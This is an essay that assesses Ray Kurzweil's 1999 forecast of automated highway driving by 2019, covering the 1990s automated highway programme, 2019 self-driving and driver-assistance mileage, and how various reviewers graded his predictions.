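# Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that highway driving would be automated by 2019

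## What Kurzweil predicted and what he had in mind

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in January 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 nearly all roads would have automated driving systems and people would no longer be allowed to drive on highways. Kurzweil is an American computer scientist and inventor whose companies built a reading machine for blind people, music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. He is also a futurist known for long lists of predictions about computers, each with a date.

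The last part of the book has a chapter for each of several future years, which Kurzweil wrote in the present tense, as if reporting from that year. He attached no probabilities to the driving forecast, gave no range of dates and named no country, so a grader has to fill in some details. The deadline is easy to set because the chapter describes the world of 2019. The most generous choice is the last day of that year, about twenty-one years after he wrote it.

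### The wording

The forecast takes up a few sentences in chapter 10, "2019", under "Business and Economics". Kurzweil writes that automated driving systems have proved "highly reliable" and are "installed in nearly all roads". People may still drive on local roads, "although not on highways", but even there the systems are "always engaged" and ready to take control to prevent an accident. He then mentions computer-controlled personal flying vehicles and ends the paragraph by predicting "very few transportation accidents".

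The timeline at the back of the book has a single line on driving for 2019, in which the systems are installed in "most roads". That is a weaker claim than "nearly all", and the line omits the ban on human drivers. The chapter is the fuller statement and the timeline looks like a summary of it, so the chapter should take precedence. The choice would matter only if the share of equipped roads in 2019 fell between half and nearly all.

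The chapter "2009" describes an earlier stage of the forecast. By that year "intelligent roads" are in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads remain mostly conventional. Once the car's guidance computer "locks onto the control sensors" of the highway, "you can sit back and relax". This passage is the best guide to what Kurzweil meant in his forecast for 2019. It shows that he had sensors in the road in mind, and that by "highways" he meant the long-distance network. Below, "highway" means a controlled-access road such as a US Interstate.

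The 2019 passage makes five claims, and a grader can check each of them without settling the others.

| Claim | Kurzweil's words | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "highly reliable" | The safety record of systems in regular use |
| Equipment in the roads | "installed in nearly all roads" | The share of roads with guidance equipment |
| Bar on human drivers | "although not on highways" | Traffic law |
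| Constant backup on local roads | "always engaged" | The share of cars whose systems can intervene at any moment |
| Few accidents | "very few transportation accidents" | Crash statistics |

Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. It is clear whether a legislature has barred people from driving on highways, but "highly reliable" and "very few" have no set threshold, so a sympathetic grader could choose almost any. The accident claim also covers all transportation, including flying vehicles, though road crashes are the natural thing to count.

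Kurzweil meant "roads" and did not write it by mistake for "cars." He put the equipment in the road in the 2009 chapter, the 2019 chapter, the timeline and the glossary, where he defined his self-driving cars by their use of special sensors in the roads. Changing "roads" to "cars" would make the forecast look much more like the technology that companies later developed.

### The paraphrase and three readings

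People often retell the forecast as "most highway driving will be automated by 2019", which is much easier to fulfill. A ban on human driving would mean that essentially every highway mile is automated, while the paraphrase would be true if a little over half were. The paraphrase also leaves out the road equipment, the backup systems on local roads and the fall in accidents.

The paraphrase also changes the measure used in Kurzweil's timeline, from equipped roads to automated driving. A country could fit every highway with sensors and still have few automated miles because hardly anyone had bought a suitable car. It could also have many automated miles on roads with no special equipment.

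To keep these versions apart, it helps to fix three readings:

- The full wording is the forecast as printed, including the bar on human driving on highways.
- The majority reading is that automated driving would account for more than half of highway miles.
- The supervised reading sets the same threshold but also counts miles driven with driver assistance, where a person still has to watch the road.

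The last two differ in who is responsible for watching the road. The usual terms for this come from SAE, the American engineering society, whose scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Shladover and Bishop describe the scale in *Road Transport Automation as a Public–Private Enterprise*, a paper for a transatlantic symposium in April 2015. A Level 1 system controls either speed or steering. A Level 2 system controls both, but the driver must monitor the road continuously and be ready to step in at once. At Level 3 the driver may turn to something else and has a few seconds' notice to take over again. A Level 4 system needs no driver within certain limits, such as a type of road or kind of weather, and a Level 5 system could go anywhere a human driver could.

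Driver assistance here means Level 2, and automated driving means Level 3 and above. Level 1 does not satisfy any of the readings. Ordinary cruise control was already familiar when Kurzweil was writing, so a reading it could satisfy would hardly be a prediction.

The scale was published after the book, but Kurzweil's predictions fit it fairly well. "Sit back and relax" describes at least Level 3. The ban on human drivers raises the requirement to Level 4, because a car can't hand control back to someone who isn't allowed to drive.

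With the total distance that vehicles travel on highways in a year (vehicle miles travelled) written as *V*, the part covered by automated driving as *A*, and the part covered with driver assistance as *D*, the three readings come to this:

- Full wording: *A*/*V* close to 1, plus the ban itself and the four other claims.
- Majority reading: *A*/*V* > 1/2.
- Supervised reading: (*A* + *D*)/*V* > 1/2.

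Each condition on mileage implies the one below it. If the supervised reading fails, so do the other two, and the forecast is wrong however its wording is interpreted. If only the supervised reading holds, the grader has to decide whether a person who must watch the road and be ready to intervene is still "driving". By Kurzweil's own description of 2009, that person surely is, because they cannot sit back and relax.

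### The automated highway of the 1990s

Kurzweil had forecast self-driving cars once before, in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in 1987 and 1988 and published in 1990. He called the self-driving device a "cybernetic chauffeur". When he restated that prediction in the 1999 book, he said the technology would become available by the end of the 1990s and that its use on major highways would be "feasible" during the first decade of the new century.

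The chapters about the future go further than this. Automated driving, which was to be feasible in the 2000s, is already in use in the 2009 chapter and compulsory in the 2019 chapter. Engineers can show that it is feasible with a handful of cars on a closed lane. But putting it into use requires road agencies to pay for the equipment and drivers to buy the cars, and making it compulsory requires a legislature to ban other cars from the road.

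Kurzweil listed the cybernetic chauffeur among his predictions that had "worked out particularly well". He cited tests under way in Los Angeles, London, Tokyo and elsewhere, and extensive trials on Interstate 15 in southern California in 1997. The consortium behind those trials, he added, expected such systems to be in place in the first decade of the twenty-first century. He was therefore partly repeating what the engineers in charge of the American programme were predicting.

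That programme began with the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, a federal law meant in part to relieve freeway congestion. The act required a demonstration in 1997 that an automated highway was technically feasible, as LAist recounts, and the National Automated Highway System Consortium was responsible for it. General Motors, Toyota, Honda, Bechtel, Lockheed Martin, the University of California, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University took part.

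Kurzweil's phrases recall a design that relied on equipment in both the road and the car. Crews set magnets into the pavement one metre apart, to work with a traffic management centre, according to *Nation's first automated highway system demonstrated in San Diego*, in Roads & Bridges. Sensors on the car detected each magnet's field as the car passed over it. The car's computer used these readings to calculate how far the car had strayed from the middle of the lane, and corrected the steering. The car used other sensors to keep its distance from the vehicle in front.

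All this was meant to increase road capacity. A computer reacts faster than a person, so cars under automatic control can travel much closer together, and a lane can carry more of them. Shladover and Bishop explain that a car with its own sensors is enough if the goal is one driver's comfort, but reducing congestion requires cars that exchange data with each other and with the roadside.

The public saw the result in August 1997. The Auto Channel's *NAHSC* (1997), the consortium's own press release, places the demonstration on a 7.6-mile stretch of I-15 north of San Diego from August 7 to 10, with more than 500 officials and other guests at the opening. Eight Buick LeSabres drove in a tight column at highway speed under automatic control. Laser Focus World's *Cars drive themselves at automated highway demo* reports seven scenarios, including a self-driving bus from Houston's transit agency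 and a "smart" tractor-trailer.

The demonstration was weak evidence for a forecast about nearly all roads. *Automated Highways and the Free Agent Demonstration* notes that the cars ran in car-pool lanes, which are about as sheltered a setting as a public highway offers. The demonstration lasted four days. It did prove that automated highway driving was possible, which was the proof the 1991 act called for.

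The San Diego demonstration also included an alternative to the design that Kurzweil adopted. *Automated Highways and the Free Agent Demonstration* lists magnet following among the functions shown, along with cars that found the road by vision and automated cars that shared it with manually driven ones. Cars of that kind need far fewer changes to the road and don't need human drivers kept off it. Kurzweil didn't mention this alternative in his summary of the tests, and his forecast for 2019 followed the design that depended on public construction.

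Kurzweil had reason to think the construction was affordable. He wrote that installing the sensors cost only about $10,000 per mile, compared with $1 million to $10 million per mile for a new highway. At $10,000 per mile, equipping the roughly 46,000 miles of the Interstate system would have cost under half a billion dollars, which is very little for a national road project. Equipping all public roads in the United States, about four million miles, would have cost some $40 billion, which is a lot but not absurd over twenty years. These figures don't include the guidance computer, sensors and controls that every car on an automated highway needs, and Kurzweil gave no estimate for those.

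The programme ended before it could test any of this. The US Department of Transportation withdrew its support soon after the demonstration, and the consortium disbanded. Research money was tight, and the department turned to the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, which aimed to develop safety aids that could help ordinary drivers within a few years. Automated highways also faced a chicken-and-egg problem, which Shladover and Bishop still saw for dedicated lanes in 2015. Road operators have little reason to set lanes aside before there are cars to use them, and carmakers have little reason to develop such cars before the lanes exist.

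Kurzweil's endnote on the subject fits a little oddly with his main text. The endnote recommends an article on the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative as an excellent overview, and the article's title refers to "human-centered" vehicles. The main text still gives the consortium's schedule for automated highways, and his two chapters about the future build on that schedule.

Most of the 2019 passage seems to describe that programme carried to completion. The equipment "in" the roads corresponds to the magnets, as do the "control sensors" of the 2009 chapter. The promise of few accidents repeats what Kurzweil wrote about the 1990s research, that automation would eliminate most accidents on the highways that had it. The ban on human drivers also has a basis in the engineering, because a closely spaced column of cars works best in a lane that excludes anyone who might brake or swerve without warning.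 Kurzweil extended this rule for special lanes to entire highways.

The constant backup on local roads matches the San Diego demonstration less well. The cars there ran on a road without pedestrians, cross traffic or parked vehicles, and the demonstration did not show that a system could guard every trip through a town. Its closest features were lane-departure warnings and obstacle detection, which belong more with the driver aids that the department later funded.

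### Whether the forecast follows from the law of accelerating returns

The book's central theory is what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. In an evolutionary process, which for him includes technology, each advance supplies tools for the next, so the time between important events keeps shrinking. Applied to computing, the law gives steady exponential growth, and Kurzweil calculates what that implies for 2019 in the endnotes. He started from a specialised neural computer of 1997 that performed about 2 billion connection calculations per second for $2,000, and assumed that this figure would double every year. Twenty-two doublings give 2 × 10⁹ × 2²², or about 8 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the same price. A $4,000 machine would then come close to the 2 × 10¹⁶ that he attributed to the human brain.

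Kurzweil did not treat driving this way. The 2019 chapter has three endnotes, one on a display that projects images onto the retina and two on computing power. He never plotted the miles of equipped road or the number of equipped cars, or said why the ban should arrive by 2019 rather than 2029. In an imaginary conversation after the 2009 chapter, he defended his predictions as resting on "technologies and trends I could touch and feel". That is accurate for driving, since he had the I-15 tests and the consortium's schedule.

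Kurzweil did not make the argument himself, but one can be built for him. If computing power doubles every year, guidance computers get cheaper and better, which lends some support to the claims about reliability and backup. It lends much less support to the other two conditions that the full wording needs. Digging up roads does not get cheaper as fast as computer chips do, and the law of accelerating returns does not help predict when a legislature will take away people's right to drive. A failed highway forecast is therefore weak evidence against Kurzweil's curve for computing power, which a grader can check directly.

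## Highway driving in 2019 measured against the forecast

Kurzweil did not name a country, and the fairest test case is the United States in 2019. His forecast grew out of an American programme, American companies had some of the largest self-driving fleets, and the federal government publishes the distance driven on each class of road. Choosing another country would not change the result, because none had barred people from driving on its highways and no carmaker had yet given its customers a working Level 3 system.

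### Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, ran the most advanced service of 2019. Its robotaxis (self-driving cars for hire, with or without an employee on board as a safety driver) covered roughly 100 square miles of suburbs southeast of Phoenix, Arizona. Boudway (2019) reported that customers had to live in the area and apply for an invitation, and that Waymo needed about six months to enrol its first 1,000. By December about 1,500 people were using the service each month, according to Insurance Journal (2019). VentureBeat put the fleet at more than 600 vehicles.

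Most Waymo rides still had a safety driver in early 2020. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10 percent had nobody behind the wheel. That is between 50 and 200 driverless rides a week.

Fortune (2018) reported in March 2018 that a small group of "early riders" could already hail a van with no one in the driver's seat. Waymo offered driverless rides more widely from late summer 2019, but only to a few hundred people. When an Axios reporter took one in February 2020, about 400 hand-picked riders had access, within roughly half of the service area (*Waymo's driverless milestone marks the start of AV race*, 2020). The regular service's roughly 1,100 paying customers always got a safety driver.

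The mileage was tiny too. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) reports 74,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. According to Schwall and colleagues' figures, 65,000 of those were driven in Phoenix from January 2019 onward, which leaves about 9,000 driven earlier or elsewhere.

Some critics doubted that even these rides were driverless. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who publishes dated predictions and grades them every January, wrote that a remote safety driver still oversaw every ride, so he did not count Waymo's operation as a driverless taxi service (Brooks, 2020). Waymo used "driverless" only for trips on which it expected no human, in the car or elsewhere, to take over any of the driving.

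This disagreement doesn't matter for the highway forecast, because the driverless cars stayed off highways and drove only on roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less. Waymo didn't announce freeway tests of its passenger cars without a human driver until January 2024, in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing*. Before that, its cars and trucks had driven on freeways with a specialist on board.

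### Driver assistance and truck tests on highways

The automation people used on highways in 2019 was driver assistance, and Tesla's Autopilot was the best-known example. It used cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and GPS to hold the car in its lane, keep its distance from the vehicle ahead and change lanes. Autopilot was a Level 2 system because the driver had to watch the road throughout.

In 2018 Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot, which suggested highway lane changes to follow the route in the car's navigation system. From April 2019 drivers could let it make those changes without confirming each one, but only if the car detected their hands on the wheel. By then drivers had covered more than 66 million miles with the feature, according to Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019). Tesla warned in the same announcement that the feature "does not make a car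 autonomous" and that drivers remained responsible for the car at all times.

Mileage for Autopilot as a whole was much higher. Fridman, a researcher at MIT, estimated in *Tesla Vehicle Deliveries and Autopilot Mileage Statistics* that Teslas worldwide had driven 1.07 billion miles on Autopilot by January 2, 2019, and projected a total of 2.34 billion by January 1, 2020, which implies about 1.27 billion miles during the year. CleanTechnica's *Over 730,000 Tesla Vehicles with Autopilot 2 & 3 on the Road* (2020) reported that, after the year ended, Fridman put the total at 2.2 billion, which lowers the figure for 2019 to about 1.1 billion.

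Fridman extrapolated these figures. He divided the latest total that Tesla had published by the number of days that Autopilot-capable cars had been on the road, then applied this daily rate to his estimates of later deliveries. The rate is the weak point, since it had fallen from 7.91 Autopilot miles per car per day in November 2016 to 4.69 in December 2018. Fridman thinks it fell probably because fewer buyers of the cheaper Model 3 paid extra for the feature.

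General Motors' Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which Autopilot did not. It worked on highways that GM had mapped in advance, and Axios' *What we're driving* describes it on the 2019 Cadillac CT6 as usable for long stretches if the driver stayed alert. A driver-attention system monitored whether the driver was alert. Super Cruise was rare, though. Customers had driven 2.5 million miles with it by about the middle of 2019, according to GM TechLink, the company's publication for service technicians.

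Audi came closest to selling automated highway driving. It designed its A8 sedan, launched in 2017, for a Level 3 system called Traffic Jam Pilot, which would have driven the car in slow traffic on divided highways at up to 37 miles per hour. Audi never activated the system for customers.

Trucks came closer than cars to driverless highway travel. On June 16, 2019, the start-up Starsky Robotics sent a truck along 9.4 miles of Florida's Turnpike with nobody in the cab. The company's chief executive told FreightWaves that a remote operator about 200 miles away drove the first and last stretches, about 0.2 miles in total (*Starsky Robotics tests first unmanned autonomous truck on public highway in Florida*).

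Although the cab was empty, people were still involved in the rest of the trip. CCJ's *Starsky makes truck history with record unmanned run* describes a truck with an unloaded trailer, travelling at 55 miles per hour in light traffic, with one escort vehicle ahead and another behind. Software kept the truck in its lane and controlled its speed, but the remote operator ordered a lane change. The operator also monitored the truck the whole way, so it is doubtful that even this run counts as automated driving.

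### The share of highway miles

The calculation needs a denominator, and FHWA's *Functional System Travel* (2020), a table from the Federal Highway Administration, supplies it. In 2019 vehicles travelled 837,397 million miles on Interstates and 293,597 million on other freeways and expressways. Together that gives

*V* = 1,130,994 million miles,

or about 1.13 trillion. This is roughly 35 percent of the 3.26 trillion miles that Americans drove on all roads. Half of *V*, the threshold for both the majority and the supervised reading, is about 565 billion miles.

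Under the majority reading, a strict count of automated highway miles (*A*) is practically zero. Waymo's driverless cars stayed on slower roads, Audi's system was switched off, and the Starsky run adds nine miles at most.

A sympathetic grader might also count test vehicles that had a safety driver on board. Waymo had driven just over 10 million self-driving miles by late 2018, according to Polycount's *Tesla's vehicles have traveled one billion miles with Autopilot engaged*, and just over 20 million by September 2020. That is about 10 million miles in nearly two years, including all of 2019. At least 6.1 million of those miles were on Phoenix roads with limits of 45 miles per hour or less, but a generous estimate would count all 10 million as highway miles from 2019.

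The truck companies need an allowance as well. Business Insider's *A little-known trucking startup just beat Tesla and Waymo* (2019) reports that one of them, TuSimple, had more than 50 trucks, and that another, Embark, drove 124,000 automated miles in 2018. If 50 trucks each drove 100,000 automated miles, about a full year's work for a long-haul truck, they would add 5 million. Rounding the total up to 20 million leaves some room for everyone else:

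*A*/*V* = 20 million / 1,130,994 million ≈ 0.0018 percent.

The supervised reading adds *D*, the miles driven with driver assistance. A generous count should use Tesla's own milestones, which give a higher figure than Fridman's estimates. Tesla announced its first billion Autopilot miles in November 2018, according to Electrek's *Tesla owners have driven 1 billion miles with Autopilot activated*. In February 2020 Andrej Karpathy, its head of artificial intelligence, spoke of "almost three billion", according to Inverse's *Tesla Autopilot just reached a huge halfway milestone toward autonomy*. The difference is just under 2 billion miles over about fifteen months.

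This estimate assumes that Tesla owners drove all 2 billion miles in 2019, in the United States and on highways. None of these assumptions is true, and each raises the share. Doubling the Super Cruise total to 5 million miles and adding the 20 million test miles gives 2.025 billion miles, or 0.18 percent of highway travel.

The largest unknown is the mileage of other brands. Nissan, Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and others also sold cars that could steer and control their speed under supervision. A ceiling on their contribution is possible without knowing how many they sold. Americans bought about 17 million new vehicles a year from 2015 to 2019, or 85 million in all. Suppose that every one of them had driver assistance and that its owner used it at the highest rate Fridman recorded, 7.91 miles a day. Over a year that comes to

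85 million × 7.91 × 365 ≈ 245 billion miles.

This is far above any plausible figure, since many of those cars had no such system and owners did not buy some of the 2019 models until late in the year. Even so, the share is 22 percent.

| What the grader counts | Miles in 2019 | Share of highway miles | Increase needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving, including tests with safety drivers | 20 million | 0.0018% | About 28,000 times |
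| The same, plus Tesla and GM driver assistance | 2.025 billion | 0.18% | About 280 times |
| Driver assistance in every vehicle sold from 2015 to 2019 | 245 billion | 22% | 2.3 times |

The highway mileage figures are estimates based on state traffic data, but any errors are too small to matter. The figures would have to be hundreds of times too high for the documented miles to fulfill the forecast under the reading that counts supervised driving. The definition of a highway also makes little difference. The share rises from 0.18 percent to 0.24 percent if only Interstates count, and falls to 0.11 percent if the whole National Highway System does, using the 1.78 trillion miles given in FHWA's *Federal-Aid Highway Travel* (2020).

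Even if every car in the country had been a Tesla, Kurzweil's forecast might still have failed. Fridman's figures for late 2018 show that the average Tesla covered about 32 miles a day, and that the average Autopilot-capable Tesla drove 4.69 miles a day on Autopilot. If Tesla owners did the usual 35 percent of their driving on highways, they drove about 11 highway miles a day, and Autopilot handled at most 42 percent of them. The comparison is rough, because some of the capable cars did not have the paid option and Tesla owners may drive on highways more than most people. But it suggests that, even counting supervised driving as automated, the forecast would have required much more use of these systems as well as many more cars that had them.

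### The five claims

The forecast fails on its full wording, as it does on the two weaker readings. The five claims in the full wording are worth checking separately because they did not all fail by the same margin.

| Claim | Verdict | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are "highly reliable" | Unproven | Good results in a small pilot on slower roads |
| Equipment is in "nearly all roads" | False | Cars carried their own sensors and maps |
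| People may not drive on highways | False | Human driving was legal in every state |
| Backup is "always engaged" on local roads | False, but partly right in kind | Only some cars could brake by themselves in an emergency |
| There are "very few" accidents | False | About 36,000 people died on US roads |

Reliability is the hardest claim to judge. Schwall and colleagues at Waymo listed every contact its cars had with anything else during 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in 2019 and the 65,000 driverless miles. There were 18, and simulations predicted that another 29 would have happened if the operator had not taken over. None of the 47 would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and nearly all involved a mistake by another road user.

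That is a good record, but it comes from one suburban area and includes no highways. The driverless cars also did not run in heavy rain or dust storms, and a threat of flash floods in February 2020 stopped them for several days. There were also too few miles to say much about deaths. At the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary drivers would be expected to have about 0.07 deaths over that distance, so zero deaths is unsurprising. Makers of the systems that the public could buy still told drivers to watch the road.

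The claim about equipment in the roads failed because the industry put the technology in the car. Waymo, Tesla and GM relied on sensors on the vehicle and didn't need magnets in the pavement. The closest thing to equipped roads were those GM mapped for Super Cruise, and the company planned to have more than 200,000 miles of them mapped by the end of 2019. Even if a map stored in the car counts as road equipment, that was only about 5 percent of the country's public roads.

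State law was moving toward permitting driverless vehicles, but no state required them. A Florida law that took effect in July 2019 allowed self-driving vehicles to travel with no human on board, as the Miami Herald reported shortly before. People could still drive their own cars, and a ban on human driving was far off. Brooks had predicted that even the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021, and none had opened by the start of 2020.

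Kurzweil's prediction of constant automated backup for drivers on local roads came closest to being right. Many new cars in 2019 had automatic emergency braking, which monitors the road ahead and applies the brakes if the driver is about to hit something. But it was far from universal, and it could not get a car out of every kind of danger. With about 17 million new vehicles a year and some 276 million registered, even a feature fitted to every new vehicle would take around sixteen years to reach the whole fleet.

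The number of accidents in 2019 would miss any reasonable threshold for Kurzweil's expectation that automated highways would eliminate "most" accidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted about 36,000 deaths that year and more than 6.7 million crashes reported to the police. About 41,500 people had died in 1998, the last full year before the book came out, so deaths had fallen by about 13 percent, and by about 30 percent per mile driven. If "most" means more than half, and the same standard applies to deaths on all roads, there should have been fewer than 21,000 deaths in 2019.

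## How graders scored the forecast

Few people have graded the driving forecast on its own. Most verdicts come from reviews of Kurzweil's whole record, which cover a hundred or more statements, only a handful of them about driving. These reviews, including his own, put his overall accuracy between under 10 percent and 94 percent, but none of the graders who explained their verdicts on the highway claims judged them correct.

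### The volunteers of 2020

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the largest grading of the 2019 chapter. He split it into 105 statements and in April 2020 asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, to rate them. The volunteers received the statements in random order and scored each from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 meaning "cannot decide". Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned answers and 24 rated every statement. This produced 3,078 judgements, about 29 per statement.

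Armstrong told the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019 and to ignore the pandemic. This instruction made no difference to the driving forecast, but it mattered for others, such as the prediction that most teaching would happen remotely, which was false in 2019 and true for a while in 2020.

About half of all the judgements were "false", 15 percent were "weakly false", 10 percent were "cannot decide", 12 percent were "weakly true", and 12 percent were "true".

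The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements. They rated all five false, and all five were about communication or virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. Each driving statement therefore got a rating better than 5 from at least one person. This is little support for Kurzweil, because a statement with 28 ratings of 5 and one of 4 would still have a mean of 4.97. Armstrong's instructions also said that a forecast of a pandemic in a particular year could count as "weakly false", a 4, if it got the year wrong. A volunteer who thought self-driving cars were merely late could have given the driving statements a 4 for the same reason.

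Half the judgements were "false", but this does not mean that half the statements were. Dan Luu, a software engineer who later reviewed the records of several futurists, used the average score of each statement instead. By this measure, 32 of the 105 statements (about 30 percent) counted as false, with averages of 4.5 or worse, and only three (3 percent) rounded to "true". Averaging pulls a statement's score toward the middle when graders disagree, so these figures understate both extremes.

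Luu also objected that volunteers could skip questions, which gives some statements more weight than others. This matters little here, because the 24 people who rated every statement supplied 82 percent of the judgements. His doubts about LessWrong readers as judges are harder to dismiss, because the volunteers chose themselves and knew whose predictions they were grading. When Armstrong first graded Kurzweil, one reader suggested using raters who didn't know who had made the predictions, and showing some of them each prediction with its meaning reversed. If people tend to agree with whatever they read, their agreement rates for the two versions would add up to more than 100 percent.

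### Luu's stricter rule

Luu published his own review in 2022. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, so he did not pick Kurzweil for his failures. He took the predictions from Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, using the version available when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis cited it in an article crediting Kurzweil with 86 percent accuracy. Luu put the accuracy at 7 percent. He left out predictions that were too vague to judge and counted near misses as wrong. Under these rules, a predicted ban on human drivers is specific enough to include, and the driving forecast is false.

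Luu blames Kurzweil's poor forecasting record mainly on his habit of expecting exponential growth in almost everything. That explanation doesn't fit the driving forecast well, because Kurzweil took his timetable from highway engineers, not from a growth curve.

A blogger who reviewed the 2019 timeline that year also marked the driving forecast as a failure, saying that 99 percent of traffic still had human drivers. The blogger gave no source for the figure.

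### Kurzweil's marks for 2009

Kurzweil graded the earlier stage of the forecast himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that Diamandis and others have repeated.

The passage on intelligent roads was one of the three he marked wrong. He treated its three sentences as a single prediction and wrote "Wrong (about ten years off)" beside it.

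Kurzweil's concession on intelligent roads is significant because he graded other predictions leniently. For example, he had predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers. He cited an estimate of about 30 per home, not counting cars, added the three dozen or so in a car, and said that the total for many homes came close to 100. He marked the prediction "essentially correct".

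Kurzweil's reasons for "ten years off" are weaker than the verdict. He pointed to the driverless-car races held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to more than 140,000 miles driven by Google's cars, and to four driverless vans that had travelled from Italy to China. He added that experts expected consumers to have such technology in about ten years. All of this concerns cars that carry their own sensors, whereas he had predicted sensors in the road, and it doesn't suggest that those were ten years away.

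The delay in Kurzweil's own mark also implies that the 2019 chapter's driving forecast was too early, though he did not draw this conclusion. If drivers could first "sit back and relax" on long-distance roads in about 2019, there was no time left for nearly all roads to get the equipment and for legislators to ban human drivers by the same year.

### The dispute over his score

Kurzweil had published a different tally earlier in 2010, in reply to a blogger who listed seven predictions that seemed wrong. Of 108 predictions, he rated 89 entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 "just wrong". By his count, 94 percent were correct or essentially correct.

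John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, attacked this tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). He named intelligent highways and self-piloting cars among the predictions he could not fit into Kurzweil's figures, because Kurzweil had not yet released his full list. The list later confirmed Rennie's point. Rennie also complained more broadly that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of his predictions had so many loopholes that they were almost impossible to prove wrong, although the ban on human drivers in the 2019 forecast has no such loophole.

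Kurzweil objected to the article, particularly to the word "foolproof", which an editor had added after Rennie reviewed the text. That part of his objection was justified, and IEEE Spectrum apologised. The correction did not affect anything Rennie wrote about cars.

Alex Knapp of Forbes also went through Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and found most of them wrong, according to The New Atlantis.

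Kurzweil's main defence against such critics was that they picked out his failures. He complained that one of them had listed eight of his 147 predictions, five false and three accurate. The objection is fair against anyone who judges his record by highway driving alone. But it doesn't affect whether this forecast came true, and it doesn't apply to graders who rate a whole chapter or choose predictions at random.

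Armstrong began by randomly choosing ten of the 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter. These included the one on intelligent roads, which he rated false. Of the ten, he found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify.

Armstrong then looked for other graders, as he describes in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). Nine volunteers made 531 judgements on 172 statements, using the same five-point scale as in 2020. They rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for their work, had almost the same instructions but was much harsher, rating 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. The Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to rate, and most statements got only one rating, so individual taste had more effect on the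 results.

| Grader | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of judgements, while Kurzweil's are shares of predictions. His 17 "partially correct" predictions are in neither column, but even if all of them counted as wrong, his share of wrong predictions would be only 14 percent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The score for 2019 may be lower partly because of the longer horizon and partly because Armstrong allowed two extra years when grading in 2013 and none in 2020.

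### Splitting the driving passage

The 2009 chapter contains 63, 108, 147 or 172 predictions, depending on who counts them and how. The way a grader divides the text affects the score, because a half-right sentence gets no credit if it is counted as one prediction but scores one out of two if it is split.

In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one of the 2013 volunteers said they had marked two statements from the passage on roads differently: "Intelligent roads are in use" was false, but "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" was true. Kurzweil therefore got one out of two for a passage that Kurzweil himself had marked wrong. The volunteer found the second statement trivial and wondered why it counted separately. Another reader replied that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so a grader should check both. A third argued that the second half adds almost no information,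 because saying that intelligent roads are mainly for long-distance travel already implies that local roads are ordinary.

The third reader has the better case. In 1999 it was easy to predict that most local roads would still be conventional ten years later, and giving full credit for this makes the passage look half right even though its new prediction failed. The sentence about local roads does help interpret the first sentence, but that help is lost when the two are graded separately. Armstrong took "predominantly" as a sign that Kurzweil expected intelligent roads to be common on long-distance routes, so a few experimental stretches would not be enough. The whole passage is therefore harder to fulfill than its first sentence alone.

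The 2019 passage also scores higher when graders split it into separate claims. A generous grader could accept "highly reliable" because of Waymo's small pilot, and give partial credit for constant backup on local roads because many new cars could brake by themselves. That would raise the score from zero out of one to nearly two out of five, though no more driving was automated.

Splitting a forecast into separate statements can also lower its score when several of them depend on the same technology. All five unanimous failures in 2020 came from the part of the chapter where Kurzweil imagined people meeting and touching through virtual reality. A grader who counted that part as one prediction would have recorded fewer failures. The same applies to driving, because systems that nobody installed in the roads cannot be "always engaged" there.

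### Benefit of the doubt and extra time

Kurzweil usually resolved vague wording in his own favour. When a critic said his prediction of displays that project images into the eye was false, Kurzweil replied that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. "Intelligent roads are in use" is just as vague. By that standard, a single highway with magnets in it might have been enough to make the prediction true, though Kurzweil did not argue this.

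In 2013, Armstrong told his volunteers to give no credit for ambiguity and to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction. For driving, the answer is clearly no, because a carmaker that had planned around intelligent roads would have lost money. In 2020, he relaxed the rule and told volunteers to follow their intuition where Kurzweil's words were unclear.

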